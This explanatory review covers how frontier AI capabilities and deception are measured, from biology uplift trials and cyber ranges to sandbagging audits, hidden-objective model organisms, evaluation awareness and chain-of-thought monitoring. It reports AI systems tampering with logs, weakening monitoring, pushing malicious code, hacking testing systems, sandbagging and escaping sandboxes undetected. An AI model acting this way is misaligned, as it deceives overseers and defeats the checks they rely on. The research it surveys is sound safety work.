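Another approach is to test whether a model helps people do harmless laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to get *E. coli* bacteria to take up new DNA. Some had an AI model to help them and others had only the internet. The difference in performance between two such groups is called uplift. The researchers chose a practical task because skill is often a greater obstacle than knowledge for an untrained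 person.

Whether a model appears to have a dangerous capability can depend on the type of task used to test it. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. In one test of laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Some of these computer-based tasks are long. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) allowed 13 hours for one on virology.

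The evidence from physical laboratories is more mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that showed a gap between models' scores on computer-based tests and their practical use to novices. But the trial had too little statistical power, perhaps because novices found the work considerably harder than experts had predicted. It also did not test whether novices could obtain the materials, and it split the work into separate tasks. The researchers caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

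### Elicitation

Good elicitation rules out failures caused by a poor set-up rather than a lack of ability. METR describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the main test on different tasks, because a scaffold tuned on the main test might fit those particular tasks too closely and produce a score that is too high.

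Small changes to how a model is tested can make a large difference to its score. Kirgis and colleagues cite researchers at the nonprofit Transluce who raised performance on a hacking test by 10% by installing missing software packages. Epoch AI found that better scaffolds improved leading models' results on a programming test by up to 20%.

A model's score also depends on how much computing it can use. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of hacking tests in which performance rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of tokens the agent could use, up to 50 million. If that amount were 10 percentage points, a tester who stopped the agent at 500,000 tokens would report a score 20 points below what an attacker could get with 50 million.

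When a test has human participants, they do much of the work of drawing out what the model can do, and novices may do it badly. People with some university training in biology may gain more from a model because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trial with novices may therefore underestimate how much the model would help a biology graduate.

Elicitation has another limit, which is that a model may deliberately do worse than it could (sandbagging).

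### The model version and its safeguards

Testers should switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, because tests with the safeguards on only measure what the public can get from it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic sells the same model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is open only to approved organisations. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 to judge the risks of the 5.1 generation. For a test of covert influence campaigns, it used a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 5.5, which was less likely to refuse because it had less safety training.

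Safeguards can lower scores even on harmless tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks. Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. In July, users had complained that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. An outside tester found that its weights were unchanged but a filter was sending the hardest tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anyone who tested Fable 5 through the public product at that time was partly testing Opus 4.8.

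Reflection used a checkpoint of Beam, a copy saved before launch, so its result doesn't cover any training that came afterwards.

Safeguards need to be tested separately from capabilities. OpenAI gave Astra requests for forbidden hacking help that used jailbreaks, which are tricks meant to get past a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky.

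### Scoring

Irregular sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by how hard it expected them to be. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The overall improvement is clear, but the difficulty labels are less reliable. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. So a model with a given score on Hard challenges may not be able to do everything easier.

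When a tester runs each task several times, the score can be the share of runs that succeed, the share of tasks solved at least once, or the share solved every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of its runs on another of Irregular's tests, CyScenarioBench, but it succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios. If an agent has a 60% chance of solving a task on each of five independent runs, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.4⁵) and an 8% chance of succeeding every time (0.6⁵). The first figure is the relevant one when an attacker can keep trying, and the second when a company needs an agent to handle every refund correctly.

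Testers also have to check that successes are real. METR runs each task six times, then uses language models, keyword searches and staff to look for reward hacking, where an agent gets credit without doing the task as intended. Several people review suspicious runs and correct the scores.

Scores from human trials also need careful interpretation. A plan that contains 13 of Reflection's 14 items could still be useless if the missing item was essential. In a small group, one person's score can also change the average a lot. If four people scored 4 and a fifth scored 14, the average would be 6. That average would hide the high score, which might be the one that matters for safety.

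### What success and failure prove

One valid success proves that a model has a capability, at least under the conditions of the test, but a model that fails may still have the capability if the test didn't reveal it.

AISI's newest cyber range, Zero Energy, is a simulated network for practising attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest yet. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier range, which simulates a small and weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger security, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

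*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. It needed just over five hours and no human help, and the speed of progress surprised AISI, according to *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026). One successful run would have been enough to prove that the model can pass the test, and the other 11 show that it does so reliably. If the runs were independent, its true success rate is probably at least 78% (95% confidence).

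We can't conclude from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures that it is unable to solve Zero Energy, because a model that succeeds only occasionally can fail every attempt in a small test. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack once in ten attempts in a joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart in July 2026. The strongest closed models, whose weights are not public, succeeded six or seven times in ten. If Kimi K3's true success rate was 10%, it had a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts (0.9¹⁰). With only five attempts, the chance of failing them all would have been 59%. A tester would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

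Repeating a test only reduces the risk that a capable model fails by chance. A thousand failures with a poor scaffold are weak evidence of what the model would do with a good one, and no statistical formula can account for methods that nobody tried.

Testers can still build a case that a capability is absent, especially if they can explain why the model fails. Anthropic's argument about CB-2, for example, relies on specific weaknesses in the model. It would fail if somebody found a way around them, such as pairing the model with a person who is strong in those areas. Partial progress is also useful evidence, because a model that always gets stuck on an early step is probably further from success than one that fails at the end. Kimi K3 got to step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models.

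Reflection concluded from its trial that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors", and said the small sample and an outlier kept it from concluding more. But these limits are reasons to doubt that conclusion, because a small and noisy trial can easily miss a real effect. Reflection could say at most that it did not find one. It does treat the trial as only one piece of evidence, and it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

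### From the score to the risk

Even a proven capability is only one part of the risk. Someone also has to want to cause harm, get past the safeguards and do whatever the model can't do for them. Reflection's trial did not test whether participants could get materials and equipment or had the practical skill to use them.

Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems if attackers used it. Its best evidence is the zero-days the model discovered, including one in a widely used database that lets an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another, in a common browser, is less alarming because Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which normally keeps a compromised page away from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Irregular also found that the model's abilities did not extend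 to fully hardened targets.

A network may also have people watching it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre noted in March 2026 that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, so a model that succeeds on an unwatched network could still be caught where people are watching. Models have improved a lot since then and may have become stealthier, but on Irregular's smaller tests GPT-6 Astra scored 52% for evading defences, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

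Developers often ask how much risk a release would add to what is already available, which is called its marginal risk. Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3 for this reason. The comparison can't show how much either model helps, because two models that both helped a great deal would look the same as two that didn't help at all. Telling these cases apart would require a comparison with a group that had neither model. Standards could also slip if each developer compares its model with the latest rival, because ten releases could each add little enough risk to pass but add a lot together.

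### Three ways a score can mislead

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of agent logs, along with reports from AISI, METR and other testers, to find out how scores go wrong. People who rely on a score usually assume that it reflects the agent's ability, that the ability will carry over to real use, and that the agent will use it safely. Each assumption can fail, and Kirgis and colleagues call these failures threats to internal validity, external validity and safety evaluation, respectively.

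A test lacks internal validity when its score is higher or lower than the agent's true ability. Agents have inflated their scores by finding the answers to hacking puzzles in blog posts, by looking up the future version of the code they were meant to fix, and by editing the program that graded them. Scores can also be too low, which is the worse error when deciding whether a model is dangerous. In some tests, errors in using tools account for more than half of failures. A bug in one of METR's tests led it to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and overly strict grading in another test lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17%.

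A test lacks external validity when performance in it doesn't predict performance elsewhere. METR found that maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed a well-known programming test. An agent may also do worse in a test than it would in practice, for example because a time limit interrupts it. Sometimes one obstacle, such as a pop-up window, stops every agent, and all of them might suddenly do better once someone removes it.

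A good evaluation score can hide harmful behaviour, as it did for an office agent that deleted databases. Some customer service agents refunded or charged customers more than twice the correct amount. Some web agents ignored rules about when to get a user's permission.

### The τ-Bench Airline case

Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer service agents, to show how much transcripts can reveal. In each of its 50 tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow the airline's written policy.

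The usual score, called pass^5, is the chance that an agent succeeds five times in a row. If an agent passes c of its n runs on a task, the score for that task is the number of ways to choose five of the passes, divided by the number of ways to choose five of the runs:

pass^5 = C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

An agent that passes nine out of ten runs of a task scores C(9, 5) / C(10, 5) = 126/252, or 50%, on that task. The test score is the average over all tasks.

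The researchers looked at the results of 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They began with tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse, since both patterns suggest a fault in the test. They then gave two language models the transcripts of failed runs, the airline's policy and the official answers, and had them judge whether the agent had really made a mistake. Finally, the researchers checked each task by hand.

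A review found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. In nine, the official answer broke the airline's policy, for instance by cancelling a booking when the policy did not allow it. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the remaining eight had errors in the database or the grading, including one where the grading program marked correct actions as wrong.

When the researchers excluded the faulty tasks, which made up half the test, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply that agents scored about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so those tasks measured almost nothing. Someone who saw only the original score would have thought the agents were about half as reliable as they were on the sound tasks.

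This result depends on whether the faults are real, because removing tasks that agents usually fail raises the average even if nothing is wrong with those tasks. A team at Amazon independently checked the same test and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. The teams disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks, so the exact number of faults is debatable, but most of them are very likely real.

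The transcripts also showed that agents with similar scores could behave very differently under pressure. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushed the agent to break the rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in, for example by granting a refund the policy did not allow.

τ-Bench doesn't test for dangerous capabilities, but the same faults could occur in a test that does. If half the tasks in a hacking test were impossible because of a bug, a dangerous model could score well below a threshold that it had really passed.

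### Should testers just build better tests?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that testers need to read transcripts, and they answer three objections. One is that a well-designed test would make this unnecessary. They accept this in theory but argue that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find, especially in long tasks. Designers also seem unlikely to discover faults like those in τ-Bench without looking at what the agents did.

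A test is meant to predict what will happen elsewhere, so it matters how an agent succeeded. An agent that copied the answer to a hacking puzzle from a blog has not shown that it could attack a company when no one has published how to do it. Testers can tell from the transcript whether the agent copied the answer or worked it out. The objection that success by an unexpected route is still success is partly right for dangerous capabilities, because a criminal only needs an attack that works, and both FrontierCyber and Zero Energy accept any route to the goal.

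The last objection is that transcripts are too long for people to read, so testers would have to rely on language models, which also make mistakes. In the τ-Bench study, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty, and people agreed on 23. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, and people agreed on 24. But of the 25 faulty tasks, GPT-5 missed only two and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed only one. This suggests that models can produce a good shortlist for people to check but are bad at making the final decision. Kirgis and colleagues also argue that spotting one kind of behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task, and that testers often learn more from reading a few transcripts closely than from extra runs.

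### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

On November 20, 2026, METR reported that the abilities AI needs to do AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updates METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do.

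METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results. If t is the time a person needs for a task, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. With h = 2 hours and b = 1, the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon is not how long the model can work, and it does not mean that every two-hour task is a coin toss. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

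Evaluations have started to lack tasks hard enough to measure what models can do. In May 2026, METR warned that its existing task set gave unreliable estimates of time horizons above 16 hours. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long human professionals take, at which its fitted success rate falls to 50%. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, that length lies beyond most of the data, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. The November update added much longer tasks, but timing human professionals on longer tasks is slower and more expensive.

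The update also added open-ended tasks that no program can grade. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them. None of the designs clearly impressed the researchers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

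Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Those subjects are also the easiest to test, so models may be strongest in the areas where testers have the most data. This makes it harder to generalise from a good score to other areas. Hacking is one of the easily tested areas, because a program can check whether an attack gained access. Checking whether a plan for growing a virus works may take weeks in a laboratory.

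The human completion times behind the time horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, notes that METR averages only the successful human attempts. Accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks are harder for people than the averages suggest. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

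Equal proportional increases in an AI's time horizon may not represent equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the AIs as tasks that take 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

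The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, although the result might have been different if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks. A regulator could reasonably use time horizons to judge how fast models are improving, but would need a test with many tasks of about 20 hours to decide whether a model has crossed, say, a 20-hour threshold.

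## Testing whether a model deceives

Capability tests rely on the model trying to do well. A deceptive model may underperform on purpose, and it may also behave well only because it has recognised that it is being tested.

### Four questions about deception

People use the word "deception" for several things, and each calls for a different record.

| Question | Record that bears on it | What an auditor could mistake for it |
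|---|---|---|
| Did the model state something it had grounds to think false? | A transcript that includes everything the model had read | An honest mistake |
| Did it hide an action? | The agent's own report, next to a log that the agent could not edit | A report that leaves out minor steps |
| Did it sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform? | Test scores before and after extra training on the task | A lack of ability |
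| Does it behave differently when it believes it is being tested? | Pairs of runs that differ only in the signs of a test | Chance differences between runs |

A false statement may be an honest mistake, so the auditor has to find out what information the model had. Suppose a coding agent runs 40 checks on a program, sees three fail, and tells its user that everything passed. The transcript contains both the failures and the report, so the agent had the information it needed, but it might have lost track of an early result in a long run. Repeating the task can help distinguish carelessness from deception, because a careless agent should sometimes report failures that never happened, while a deceptive agent's errors should mostly make it look good.

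If the model relied on its own judgement, the auditor can ask it about the same facts directly. AISI did this after its July incident, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated replications of the original test, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people.

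To find hidden actions, the auditor compares a log of what the agent did with what the agent reported. The log has to be kept where the agent can't tamper with it, because agents sometimes interfere with their logs. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to tamper with their own run records, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

A developer may state in a system card that it found no signs of deception. That statement only summarizes tests like the ones below, so the reader needs to know which of the four questions the developer tested and how.

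### Anthropic's exercise with a hidden objective

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model can't be sure whether the model is honest or the audit was poor. To measure how good audits are, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and see whether auditors who haven't been told what it is can find it. They call these models "model organisms", after the lab animals that biologists study.

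Anthropic ran an exercise of this kind in March 2025. Its researchers gave a model an objective, a form of reward hacking, and then trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that four teams of people investigated the model and three of them found the objective.

The project also introduced the technique of having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and later auditors adopted it. A model that has learned to withhold information when it answers questions may still reveal it when it writes as the user. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) groups auditing methods by the access they need: searching the training data for the origin of a suspicious behaviour, questioning the model, and examining its weights and activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text).

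Three of the four teams succeeded, which shows that people can find an objective that a model conceals. But with only four teams and one model, it is hard to tell how much access auditors need, since the teams may also have differed in skill or luck. The exercise also included no harmless models, so it did not measure false alarms. The same people could not repeat the exercise once they knew the answer.

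AI auditors can start afresh in each conversation. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent held hundreds of parallel conversations with a model and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

### How much access an auditor needs

Sheshadri and colleagues made a much larger comparison. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right.

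The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most trials it had one additional tool. These are some of the results:

| Additional tool | Access it requires | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Summaries of 50 automated conversations with the model | Chat | 30.9% |
| Forcing the first words of the model's reply | Control over the exact text the model receives | 51.6% |
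| Having the model write the user's messages | Control over the exact text the model receives | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text outside a chat | Control over the exact text the model receives | 58.0% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | The model's internals | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require the model's weights, but they need more than an ordinary chat window. They also came with a second AI model that wrote many varied prompts. Without that second model, the same techniques did no better than chat, partly because the investigator rarely used them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the investigator never tried it.

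One model gave glowing feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation. The investigator then had the model write the user's messages, and the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, so it checked how the model treated people from different AI companies. It then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

Tools that read or changed the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models most strongly trained not to confess. Pushing a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it did not have, so the investigator followed false leads.

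Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which group a real deceptive model would resemble.

A clean audit is more reassuring when the audit is more likely to find a hidden behaviour that exists. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour before testing it. If the audit would find such a behaviour 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5% (0.042 / 0.942). If the audit would find it only 22% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 8%.

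Even these figures may overstate how well the audit works, because every model in AuditBench had something to find and the investigator had ten guesses. On the other hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model by current standards, and a better investigator might make better use of access to internals.

Audits also work best on behaviours that the model puts into words. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that reason about medical cases and had an AI auditor look for them. The more often a model mentioned its bias, the more often an auditor without access to the model's internals found it (correlation 0.79). Access to internals helped the auditor find biases about race, but one method that used internals made it less successful at finding biases about age.

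### Catching a model that sandbags

A model that sandbags on a test of dangerous capabilities could seem safe enough to release without extra protections. Sandbagging can happen without a plan by the model. A developer might cause it accidentally, for example by trying to remove a dangerous ability but only hiding it. A malicious developer might cause it on purpose.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by AISI and its partners. One team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, they had to score at least ten percentage points higher, which showed that they still had the ability. The other three did not sandbag but could have odd behaviors, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious. A second team had to identify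 which models were sandbagging.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Reading transcripts, trying different prompts, and probing activations for signs of deception | Training the models |
| Time limit | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Tossing a coin for each model would give an average of 2.5 correct answers. In the first phase, the auditors missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless models, mainly because they relied too much on transcripts and prompting. The probes, simple statistical tests for a pattern in a model's activations, did somewhat better. They correctly flagged one sandbagger, but harmless habits in other models also triggered them.

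Training worked best. When the auditors trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question, its full performance returned. Training on questions from a different test did not restore it. The scores of harmless models sometimes rose too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

A tester may not need to know whether a model was sandbagging, meaning deliberately underperforming. Suppose a model scores 30% on a hacking test and 60% after brief training on one example. The tester can't tell whether the model was sandbagging or learned something from the example. In either case, an attacker who can train the model could get 60%, so the developer should use the higher score when deciding on protections. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now to remove possible sandbagging.

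The first team trained underperformance directly into the models. This made the auditors' task harder in one respect, because if a model decided on its own to sandbag, its reasoning might reveal this. But such a model might also resist training in ways that these models did not, so the good results from training may not carry over. Taylor and colleagues also caution that one team of auditors and a handful of models are too few to estimate how often such methods succeed.

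The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that, at the end of 2025, AISI had found that models could sandbag when prompted to, but had no evidence that they attempted it spontaneously. Developers have started to address the question in their own reports. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

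### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It complicates almost every test of deception, because a model may behave well in a test and badly in use.

Suppose a model deceives its users in 10% of the runs it takes to be real and never in a run it recognises as a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see deception in 2% of test runs (0.2 × 10%). If the next version recognises 95% of tests, they will see it in 0.5%. Measured deception would fall to a quarter of its earlier rate, although the model's behaviour towards real users had not changed.

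Current models often consider whether they are being evaluated. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网. This figure doesn't show how often Mythos 5.2 believed it was in a test, because a model can consider the question without concluding that the answer is yes.

Developers often measure awareness by having another model search the reasoning for explicit mentions of being tested. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, point out that this gives only a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without writing it down. They cite AISI results from an Anthropic system card on two older models:

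| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested without a prompt to do so | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The second row suggests that the newer model was much better at recognising tests and much less likely to mention them, although the first row alone would suggest that awareness had fallen by about four fifths. However, a model that identifies a test when asked may not have thought about it during the task, because the question itself raises the possibility.

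Researchers could avoid both problems if they could detect a model's awareness of being tested directly in its activations. To test this, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for reading the model's activations, without using any information about what the sign meant. None reliably predicted when the sign would appear. This was supposed to be an easy case, because the model relied on obvious clues.

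The sign also showed that recognition can be uneven. With no special instructions, the model added the sign to 90.8% of answers on a well-known multiple-choice exam and 7.7% of answers in ordinary conversations. It never added the sign on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that tests whether models refuse.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds mixed evidence on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness had little effect on the behaviour of open-weight reasoning models. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety test, and Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being evaluated. In another experiment, models scored as safer after training on documents about how evaluations work, although they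 never mentioned being tested. The rate of stated awareness therefore doesn't establish whether a good score is genuine.

Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested after the July incident, and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether this was due to better training or to awareness of being evaluated. Either could explain the lower rate of attacks. Paired tests would provide better evidence. Both versions would have the same task and the same opportunity to attack, but one would contain fewer signs of being a test. If the newer models attacked more often in that version, awareness would explain at least part of the improvement.

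Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat an attack in a test as important evidence of a failure, even if the model thought everyone involved was simulated. This seems reasonable given their results, since a model that reaches that conclusion on invalid grounds could also reach it about real people.

### What a clean test says about rare deception

Even if a model can't recognise tests, testers can easily miss a behaviour that is rare. Suppose a model deceives with probability p in each run. The chance of seeing no deception in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

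(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Suppose testers find no deception in 3,000 runs. The true rate could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If customers run the model ten million times a day, that would be 10,000 cases a day, though the true number could be much lower, or zero. To bring the upper limit down to one case a day, the testers would need 30 million runs without deception, as many as customers make in three days.

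The limit is higher if the runs are not independent. If the 3,000 runs are 30 attempts at each of 100 prompts, and whether the model deceives depends entirely on the prompt, the testers have only 100 independent observations. The limit is then 3%, or 300,000 cases a day.

The limit is also higher if the testers miss some cases. If they catch only half, it doubles to about 6/n, which for 3,000 independent runs gives a limit of 20,000 cases a day. AISI treats its counts of cheating in tests as lower bounds because the monitor that searched the transcripts may have missed some attempts.

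Test runs for deception have to resemble ordinary use. If a model deceives only when it has failed at a task and its user is impatient, extra runs of a test that contains no such situations will not reveal the deception. Extra runs will also not reveal it if the model recognises the test and behaves honestly during it.

Testers can partly get around these limits by creating situations in which deception is more tempting. A few hundred such runs may reveal more than millions of routine ones. AISI once did this by accident, when a configuration error made a hacking test impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. One case like this proves that a model will cheat under some conditions, but the rate of cheating in such a test can't be used to predict how often customers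 will see it.

Logs of real use avoid the problem of unrealistic tests, and they cover far more runs than tests do. But someone has to find the deceptive runs. If a model completes ten million runs a day and a monitor wrongly flags one honest run in 1,000, the monitor will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, and a few dozen real cases would be hard to find among them.

### How far to trust the chain of thought

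Those cases would be much easier to find if models always wrote down what they were doing and why. Monitors, usually other AI models, can read an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that thought for longer also tended to be easier to monitor.

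A stated intent to deceive in a model's reasoning is usually strong evidence of deception. If an agent writes that it will conceal a failed check and then does so, an honest mistake is very unlikely. Reasoning that mentions no such intent is much weaker evidence of honesty, because the agent may not have written its intentions down.

A model's reasoning can still be useful. When OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their records and weaken the monitoring of OpenAI's internal work, their reasoning remained transparent. METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself.

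Findings from late 2026 suggest that this advantage is shrinking. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), says that some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers anticipated.

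One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. A model that can do this could also work out how to mislead someone without leaving a written trace, although the test doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra does so.

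In AISI's tests, recent models were also better than older ones at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to, but they still had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. Because AISI gave explicit instructions, its results don't indicate how often models do this in ordinary use. OpenAI had earlier found that its reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning, even when they knew about a monitor. Monitoring itself also seems to affect what models write. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor was watching, and Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning included a statement that evaluators were reading it.

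Monitoring only an agent's actions is a poor substitute for reading its reasoning. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded undetected, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the 45% excludes the 64% of episodes in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Across all episodes, it escaped undetected in about 16% (0.36 × 0.45). AISI had also switched off the safeguards on this pre-release version. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

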